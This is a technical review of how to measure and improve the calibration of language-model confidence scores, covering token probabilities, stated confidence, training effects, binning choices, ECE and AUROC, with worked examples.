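$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad R(p) = qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

| Probability given to A | Expected loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
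|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

The loss is lowest when *p*, the model's probability for A, equals the true frequency of 0.6. The reward keeps rising with *p* until the model always picks A, giving it a probability of 1 even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the first half of this argument to whole answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence could lower its log loss. If its answers at 70% confidence were right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence to 60% would reduce the loss. They assume that models learn easy improvements during pre-training, which is plausible but unproven. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

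In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can maximise a right-or-wrong reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They say that every best solution has this form, which is too strong, because splitting the probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward never penalises certainty, and it favours certainty on questions the model can't tell apart. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO, average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though reasoning accuracy improved.

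### Training one model in three ways

*Know When You're Wrong* gives the most direct comparison of training methods. It trains separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each copy trained for 1,600 steps on data from the same 35,000 examples. The averages below cover seven tests, including trivia, school maths and common-sense questions.

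| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both ranking and calibration by a wide margin. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, so the table doesn't show reinforcement learning making calibration worse. The paper attributes these smaller gains to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays near 1. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mostly shows that SFT can correct a confidence score that stays overconfident under further GRPO or DPO. DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because its rejected answers on maths and trivia were empty strings instead of plausible mistakes.

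The paper sorts the starting model's answers to the yes/no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of them, average confidence rounds to 1.000, yet accuracy climbs steadily from 65% to almost 100%. The scores are useless as probabilities, but their order still carries a lot of information about accuracy, in digits that most software would round away.

Plaut and colleagues found the same combination in 14 chat models. Most were clearly overconfident, but AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the weakest model to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and it rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83). Calibration error was not clearly related to accuracy. AUROC may have risen partly because the questions were easier for the better models, but for most models the confidence scores still ranked answers better than chance.

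Extreme scores do make a threshold hard to control. In another experiment, *Know When You're Wrong* let the model look up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31% for the starting model, but from under 2% to about 84% after SFT. With look-ups on 58% of questions, the SFT model got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every question. When each version looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 7.9 points for the starting model and 8.3 for the SFT model, so most of the benefit of SFT came from being able to choose how many questions to look up.

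### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which changes what the probability of the answer token measures. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions and content moderation, using 500 examples for each task, and tested each model on the task's own dataset and a related one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than reinforcement learning with GRPO in all 12 comparisons, while GRPO gave higher accuracy in 11. For the largest model on the common-sense questions, ECE was 0.168 before training, 0.060 after SFT and 0.148 after GRPO.

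The GRPO models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models learned to answer at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Two tests suggest that the reasoning matters a lot. First, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before training. Between 95% and almost 100% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong, so GRPO had almost no low-confidence responses to reinforce.

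The second test replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The answer token's probability mainly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, so it can be near 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

Their remedy still trains the reasoning with GRPO but trains the answer token separately. The target for that token is full probability on the answer if it is right and an equal split among the options if it is wrong. This reduced ECE in all 12 comparisons with ordinary GRPO and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. On the two datasets used for training, ECE was still higher than after SFT.

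Nakkiran and colleagues found that pre-trained models were underconfident, rather than overconfident, on school maths when they reasoned before answering. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed. The most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the individual attempts were wrong.

### Exceptions to the pattern

The choice of reward and the details of the algorithm can affect calibration more than whether a model is trained with reinforcement learning, so the rule that SFT calibrates and reinforcement learning inflates confidence is too simple. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares several reinforcement-learning algorithms on synthetic data, and its analysis uses rewards for accurate probabilities, not just right answers. Standard GRPO ended with an ECE of 0.239. Without the step that divides rewards by their spread within each group, ECE was at most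 0.005. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, stayed at or below 0.008. Accuracy was the same throughout.

SFT can also damage calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which is SFT on examples of following requests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the tuned versions were overconfident. They attribute this to distribution shift, since the tuning data differ from the exam. This fits with the good SFT results above, where the models trained on the test tasks or closely related ones. Log loss rewards matching the frequencies in the training data, which may differ from those the model encounters in use.

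Long training adds to the problem because a model that already fits its training labels can reduce the loss further just by assigning those labels higher probability. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) tracked RoBERTa during fine-tuning on pairs of Quora questions and found that its average confidence rose on familiar, unfamiliar and wholly unrelated text.

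*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) poses the broadest challenge. It fine-tuned six models for translation, question answering and maths, and tested how well 12 confidence scores ranked their outputs, measured by how much average quality improves when the least confident outputs are dropped. After supervised fine-tuning, the ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104.

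That even split may be partly an artefact. The results for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal and opposite, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation. High entropy is a sign of doubt, because it means the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the study treated high entropy as high confidence, it would have counted the same improvement once as a gain and once as a loss, which would produce this pattern. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in maths. The study's advice to test a score again after fine-tuning holds either way.

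### When to use this score

A developer can always get these probabilities from a model running on their own hardware. With a hosted model, access depends on whether the provider returns token probabilities, and some providers return them only for the few most likely tokens. If a permitted label is not among those tokens, the correction for formatting is only approximate.

Probability-based confidence is the best first choice when the answer is one of a few labels and the model gives it directly. It needs no extra samples, and it makes finer distinctions than asking the model to choose from ten confidence phrases. The developer should store the log probabilities unrounded, because an overconfident model's probabilities may differ from one answer to the next only in the later decimal places.

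For a model that reasons first, the probability of the final token is a weak basis for accepting an answer. For long free-text answers, an average over tokens is also weak because it mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. In both cases, the yes/no check is an alternative that takes little compute, and agreement between several samples is worth trying if the budget allows. If the provider returns no probabilities, the developer has to use agreement or stated confidence.

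Whichever version the developer chooses, they will probably have to measure its quality themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The developer will also need to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, because a new round of training can raise accuracy while an old threshold still accepts the wrong answers.

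## Confidence that a model states in words or numbers

A developer who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model that returns text, and with commercial models it is often the only cheap confidence score available. Michael and colleagues could get token probabilities from OpenAI for GPT-4o, limited to the five most likely tokens at each step, but none for its reasoning model o3. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé list Anthropic's Claude among the services that return no token probabilities. The main alternative is to measure agreement between repeated answers, but four answers cost about four times as much as one. In the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, asking for a label and a confidence score cost only 1.7 times as much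 as asking for the label alone.

### How to ask for a score

The prompt has to set a scale and define what the score refers to. In most of their tests, Michael and colleagues ask the model to reason, answer, and then give a number from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability for every option, and its confidence is the probability of the option it chose. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks for confidence in a separate request after the model has answered, and includes the question and the model's answer. The model replies with one of ten phrases, as in the example in the first section, or with a whole number from 0 to 100. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ask for a best guess and its probability together, with no reasoning.

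The order of the score and the answer matters in principle because a model writes from left to right. A score given before the answer can't depend on it, so it is a forecast of whether the model will get the question right. A developer could use such a forecast to send a hard question elsewhere before the model answers it. If the score comes afterwards, it is a judgement of one particular answer. Nearly all the results below come from scores given after the answer, so they are weak evidence of how well asking beforehand would work.

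### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows their published figures averaged over those models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% |
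| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% |

Accuracy rose strongly with confidence, but the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the rows above by their number of questions gives about 81% and 72%. The first figures must therefore come from a different kind of average, but confidence exceeds accuracy by nine points in both cases.

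The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. The simplest explanation is a statistical one, that confidence scores are noisy and so change less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. This makes the scores too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A stated confidence of 85% can therefore correspond to different accuracies on different sets of questions, and a change in the mix of tasks can make an old threshold unsafe.

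Difficulty also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, while the small open model Llama-3.1-8B was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 89%. A developer who compared their confidence scores would trust the less accurate model.

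These figures cover only questions that got a usable reply from every model, including 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. A deployed system can't drop the other questions, so it needs a rule for replies with no readable score. The figures may also not hold for newer models, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the companies rarely publish such figures themselves.

### LifeEval: changing the difficulty and nothing else

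SciQ and the logic puzzles differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to isolate the effect of difficulty by giving every question the same form. Each question gives an age that an American man or woman has reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

US life tables give the true probability, so no one has to wait for a death to mark the answer. Let *q_i(s)* be the chance that a person of sex *s* who reaches age *i* dies at that age. For someone who has reached age *a*, the chance that a guess *k* is within *r* years is

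$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s)\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*. If a man has reached 25, the guess is 78 and the margin is five years, the sum runs from 73 to 83. The best possible guess for each question also has a known probability of success, which averages 56.8% over all the questions. A question's difficulty is 1 minus its probability.

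| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Growth of overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Scores that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups guessed about equally well, but the reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. For the chat models, overconfidence grew by about seven points for every ten-point increase in difficulty, a growth figure of about 0.7. A model that guessed well but gave the same confidence for every question would have a figure close to 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a figure of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so its confidence hardly changed with the question. Across all 11 models, average confidence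 was 34.2% for the one-year margin, compared with a true figure of 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, compared with a true figure of 92.0%.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every reply for signs that the model was using the life tables themselves. It found strong evidence in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of o3's. It found almost none in replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4 itself, yet both had a lower ECE (0.040 and 0.063) than every chat model.

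LifeEval is also unusual because a model can work out the uncertainty from population statistics. On most questions, it has to detect that its own answer may be wrong, and reasoning models were less reliable at this. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied HaluEval answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were true, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the 11.

### Standing by an answer and being right

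Kumaran asks whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of correctness or mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In the first stage of the experiment, the model answers a multiple-choice question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence in that answer. Neither request mentions a later decision. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again, without its confidence score, and chooses whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. This second prompt warns that some questions have no correct option and advises caution.

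Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B did this without reasoning first. Each took a set of four-option factual questions and a harder set of ten-option science and maths questions, which makes eight combinations of model and question set. For each score, Kumaran computed one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model stood by from those it withheld. The "decision–truth gap" is the second AUROC minus the first.

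| Score | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Stated phrase | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

The AUROC range for stated numbers excludes one combination, in which Gemma 4 gave a confidence score of 100 more than 98% of the time. Kumaran recalibrated the token probabilities but not the stated scores, so comparing the ECEs of the two would be unfair.

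Stated confidence predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and they predicted the model's decision about as well as they predicted correctness. In every combination, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

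A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence reflects only a belief about correctness. Suppose a model has only a rough estimate of whether it is right and withholds its answer whenever that estimate is below 0.7. The estimate would then predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran tests this explanation against another, in which stated confidence combines evidence about the answer with a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

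The test uses token probability as a stand-in for the evidence. A regression predicts each stated score from it:

$$c_{\text{stated}}=\alpha+\beta\,c_{\text{token}}+\varepsilon$$

The residual *ε* is the part of the stated score that token probability can't explain. If stated confidence were just evidence plus random error in the report, *ε* should predict neither correctness nor the decision. If stated confidence also contained a readiness to commit, *ε* should predict the decision but not correctness.

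When confidence was stated in phrases, the part of it that token probability couldn't explain predicted the decision in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse regression, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't explain predicted both, with median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

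Token probability is an imperfect stand-in, but that probably didn't create the result. If it had missed much of the evidence that goes into stated confidence, the residual should have predicted correctness better than chance. The residual is also unlikely to be random error confined to the confidence report, because it affects a decision made in a separate request.

It is less clear that the leftover part is a readiness to commit. A model could also produce it by consistently mistaking certain wrong answers for correct ones, stating high confidence in them and standing by them. This distinction matters little for routing, because in either case part of the score doesn't help find wrong answers.

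Measurements inside the models agree with the behavioural results. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered, before any mention of withholding. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also derived a direction linked to stated confidence from this activity and removed the part shared with token probability. When Gemma 4 was pushed towards low confidence along that direction at the point where it decides whether to withhold, it withheld more answers.

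A developer might ask a model for its confidence and then ask it to confirm or retract the answer, treating the two replies as separate safeguards. These results suggest that both safeguards would often fail on the same answers.

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models on four sets of questions. The decision–truth gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. But token probability was no longer clearly the better score, since stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of the seven combinations where token probability was available. For Qwen 3 on the science and maths questions, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probability. This fits the finding in the previous section that answer tokens nearly always have a probability close to 1 once a model has reasoned to a conclusion. Stated confidence may therefore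 be the better score for reasoning models, though both are imperfect.

### How much the measurement method matters

Comparisons between stated and token confidence depend heavily on the text that precedes the answer when its token probability is computed. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They varied only that text, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same. When the text was just the question, token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, the average for token confidence rose to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change clearly reversed which score ranked answers better. A developer comparing the two scores should compute token probabilities with the prompt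 the system will use, as Kumaran did for the models that didn't reason.

A model's stated confidence depends on whether it uses words or numbers. The models in Kumaran's study rated the same answers both ways, and the rank correlation between the two ratings never exceeded 0.51. For Gemma 3 on the science and maths questions it was 0.03, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Gemma 3's ECE on those questions was 0.087 with phrases and 0.318 with numbers, although it gave a usable number for only 307 of the 500 questions. We therefore can't assume that a threshold chosen for one scale will work on the other.

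The wording of an answer also affects how much confidence a model states in it. Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate without saying who had written them. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, possibly because they usually write the standard form themselves. They also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

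When they paired the correct answer to a question with a plausible wrong one, the correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average, which is their most worrying result for anyone using a model to check answers. The correct answer scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%, so it wins 55% of the time if ties count as half. The average AUROC of 0.702 comes from comparing answers to different questions, so much of it may reflect the model's ability to tell which questions are hard. That ability helps in deciding which questions to route elsewhere, but it helps little in choosing between two candidate answers.

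### Scores bunched on a few round values

Models tend to state the same few confidence values repeatedly. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, its stated confidence took only eight different values, and more than half of the scores were exactly 95%. They found similar bunching on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This leaves few places to put a threshold. On the film reviews, withholding 23.6% of the labels gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold withheld 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A developer who needed 98% would have to use the second threshold and withhold labels for another 16% of the reviews, even though the first fell short by only 0.1 percentage points.

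Bunching can also distort comparisons between scores. Researchers often summarise selective prediction by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers withheld. Bunched scores give only a few points on this curve, and joining them with straight lines assumes thresholds that don't exist. Joining them with steps shows only what a developer could achieve. Agreement between four samples ranked best of five methods when the area was calculated with straight lines (0.808), but last when it was calculated with steps (0.683).

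If token probabilities are available, they can spread the stated scores out. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over these alternatives:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The score is then 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. The formula treats the digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On the film reviews, it increased the number of distinct scores from eight to 630, and the developer who needed 98% accuracy could reach it by withholding 28.1% of the labels. Average AUROC over the four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main gain was a finer choice of thresholds.

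Without token probabilities, a developer can ask the model for the two most likely labels and a confidence for each. This raised AUROC to 0.689 and cost 2.3 times as much as asking for a plain label. The scores still bunched together, with five values covering 93% of them.

### Training a model to state better scores

Training can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy and still make it worse at ranking answers. Ma and colleagues found that overconfidence in token probabilities rose under reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, as described in the previous section. They also measured stated confidence on five maths tests. Its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, but its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so the scores were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

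This reward takes no account of the stated score. A method called RLCR adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. With *z* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

If the model states confidence *c* and its answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.139, an AUROC of 0.753 and an accuracy of 56.5%. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence score separately so that learning one doesn't interfere with the other. It reached an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%.

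The starting scores limit what such rewards can achieve. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward scores that the model actually produces. If *π_i* is the probability that the model states score *i*, *u_i* the expected reward for that score and *J* the average reward, the push towards score *i* is

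$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where *η_i* is the raw value that the model assigns to the score before softmax. If a model states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, the push towards 0.3 is tiny, even when 0.3 would be the right score.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all its answers is still 0.6. They then select equal numbers of answers for each target, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence scores from all the answers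 but reasoning only from the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on maths and on new data, eight sets of general questions. Both measures range from 0 to 100.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, new data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.36 | 71.90 | 46.94 | 65.71 |
| CalibSFT | 14.23 | 79.93 | 25.49 | 61.20 |
| RLCR | 14.46 | 82.36 | 31.17 | 69.38 |
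| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.59 | 86.32 | 18.20 | 71.31 |

On maths, CalibSFT improved both measures. On the new data, it nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 65.71 to 61.20. The untrained model got about 45% of those questions right and its ECE was 47 points, so its average confidence was probably around 90%. Learning to state lower numbers would remove much of that error without helping to identify the wrong answers. After training, the scores were closer to the model's actual accuracy but worse for choosing which answers to withhold.

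When Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning after CalibSFT, the ranking recovered, and four of the five methods they tested had a higher AUROC on the new data than the untrained model. Calibration still transferred imperfectly. For example, DCPO without CalibSFT had an ECE of 12.16 on maths but 32.41 on the new questions.

Finer confidence scales also raised AUROC. After CalibSFT and RLCR, AUROC on the new data was 67.73 with only "low", "medium" and "high", 69.36 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 71.23 with steps of 0.05. Reducing the steps to 0.01 added less than a tenth of a point.

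## How to draw the curve and test what it shows

A developer who wants to act on a confidence score should draw a separate calibration curve for each task, using graded answers to the kind of questions the system will handle. Each point should show the number of answers and a confidence interval for their accuracy. The developer should also compute ECE and AUROC from the individual answers, because a curve can look nearly perfect even when the score is poor at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

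### Collecting the answers

The test questions should come from the traffic the system will handle, and the test should use the same model version, prompt and confidence scale as the system will. The number of wrong answers matters more than the total number of questions. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 25 errors on 500 questions, and any estimate of the confidence scores that wrong answers receive depends on those 25.

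Mistakes in marking can look like properties of the model. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, checked free-text answers that a program had marked by matching strings, and found that 83 of the 168 "errors" were correct. One was "(1+√5)/2", where the answer key had "golden ratio". In another dataset, the software filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a score in the reply, and these defaults made up 980 of one model's 1,500 scores. The developer should leave replies with no answer or no readable score out of the curve, but still count them.

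### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of the confidence scale, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. Equal-count bins hold equal numbers of answers, so they are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare. Language models mostly give high scores, so with equal-width bins the lower part of the curve is based on very few answers. Equal-count bins give every point roughly the same uncertainty. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) reports that most of the literature on reliability diagrams favours this.

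Equal-count bins can't fill in the low end of the curve if the model never gives low scores. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) used 20 equal-count bins to plot models' probability-based confidence in factual statements. The plotted models' raw scores included too few low values to draw the whole curve.

The choice of bins also changes ECE, sometimes by a lot. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had models answer MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. They then computed ECE in several ways from the same answers.

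| Bins | ECE, GPT-5.2 | ECE, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| 10 equal-count | 0.051 | 0.078 |

GPT-5.2's highest ECE is double its lowest, although neither its answers nor its scores changed. This happens because the scores bunch at a few values. Across the six main models and three question sets, the three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of the total, so a small shift in a bin boundary can move many answers into another bin. With a scale from 0 to 20, the difference in GPT-5.2's ECE between equal-width and equal-count bins fell from 0.031 to 0.006. For bunched scores, it is often simplest to give each common value its own bin and merge the rare ones with their neighbours.

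ECE tends to come out too high when bins hold few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time and each bin holds 20 answers. Chance moves a bin's accuracy about seven percentage points from its true value on average, so ECE comes out at about 0.07 even though the true error is zero. With 200 answers per bin, it would be about 0.02. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias in simulations based on image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and smaller with equal-count bins, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the dataset.

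In very wide bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, as *Calibrate* (2022) points out. For example, a bin might hold 100 answers at 0.91 confidence that are all right and 100 answers at 0.99 that are 90% right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero, but confidence differs from accuracy by nine points at each score, and the answers with the higher score are less accurate. A developer can start with ten equal-count bins and check whether five or twenty give a similar picture.

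Every point on the plot needs the number of answers behind it. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) does this with a histogram of the scores under the curve. Each point also needs an interval for its accuracy. The Wilson interval works well for small bins and for bins where every answer is right. With *n* answers, an accuracy of *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

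### A correlation of 0.997 with an AUROC of 0.60

Suppose a developer marks 1,000 answers and gets the results below. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% |
| 0.65 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 42–75% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 66% | 52–78% |
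| 0.85 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 66–82% |
| 0.95 | 800 | 680 | 120 | 85% | 82–87% |

Accuracy rises from each bin to the next, and the correlation between the five confidence values and the five accuracies is 0.997. Confidence looks much worse when judged on single answers, with an AUROC of about 0.60 and an ECE of 0.097. The top bin contains 120 of the 184 errors, so any threshold that accepts that bin will accept those errors.

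The correlation of 0.997 is high because it compares averages, and it means only that the five bin averages lie close to a straight line. Each bin counts once, so the 20 answers at 0.55 have as much influence as the 800 at 0.95. Averaging also removes the difference between right and wrong answers inside a bin. The differences between bins account for only 4% of the variance in whether an answer is right. Over all 1,000 answers, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.20, with each answer marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

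AUROC keeps the single answers. The 816 correct and 184 wrong answers form 150,144 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 47,351 pairs, the wrong one does in 18,441, and the other 84,352 are ties, nearly all of them between two answers at 0.95. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{47{,}351+\tfrac12\times 84{,}352}{150{,}144}\approx 0.60$$

Real scores usually vary within a bin, and the curve doesn't show whether the correct answers in a bin have the higher scores. AUROC would be 0.87 if every correct answer in the top bin scored slightly higher than every wrong one there, and 0.32 if the order were reversed, but the five points on the plot could be identical in both cases. The developer should therefore compute AUROC from the raw scores, not from bin averages. The raw scores can also rank answers better than the plot suggests, as with the small Qwen model whose scores mostly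 rounded to 1.000 but still ranked its answers well.

The intervals show little evidence that accuracy rises on the left side of the curve. The lowest two bins differ by ten points, but a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.5, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy. The first and third bins aren't clearly different either (*p* ≈ 0.2). Even if the true accuracies of the lowest two bins were 50% and 60%, the lowest bin would come out above the second in more than one in five new samples of the same size. The developer would need nearly 400 answers in each bin to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. There is much stronger evidence that the top bin is more accurate than the one below it (*p* ≈ 0.01).

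### High correlations in a 2024 study

*Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes LePe, a method for fine-tuning a model to state its confidence after each answer. LePe asks the model each training question many times, changing the wording and shuffling the options, and uses the share of correct answers as the target confidence. For Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, the paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between confidence and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions.

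Their formula computes this correlation across bins, counting each bin once. A threshold test in the same study is more informative about single answers. The model got 57.2% of all questions right. It stated more than 55% confidence on 38.4% of them and got 77.4% of those right, which implies that it got about 45% of the rest right. If the score is reduced to "above 55%" or "not above 55%", its AUROC is about 0.66. The training produced a useful score, but a correlation of 0.98 greatly exaggerates how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

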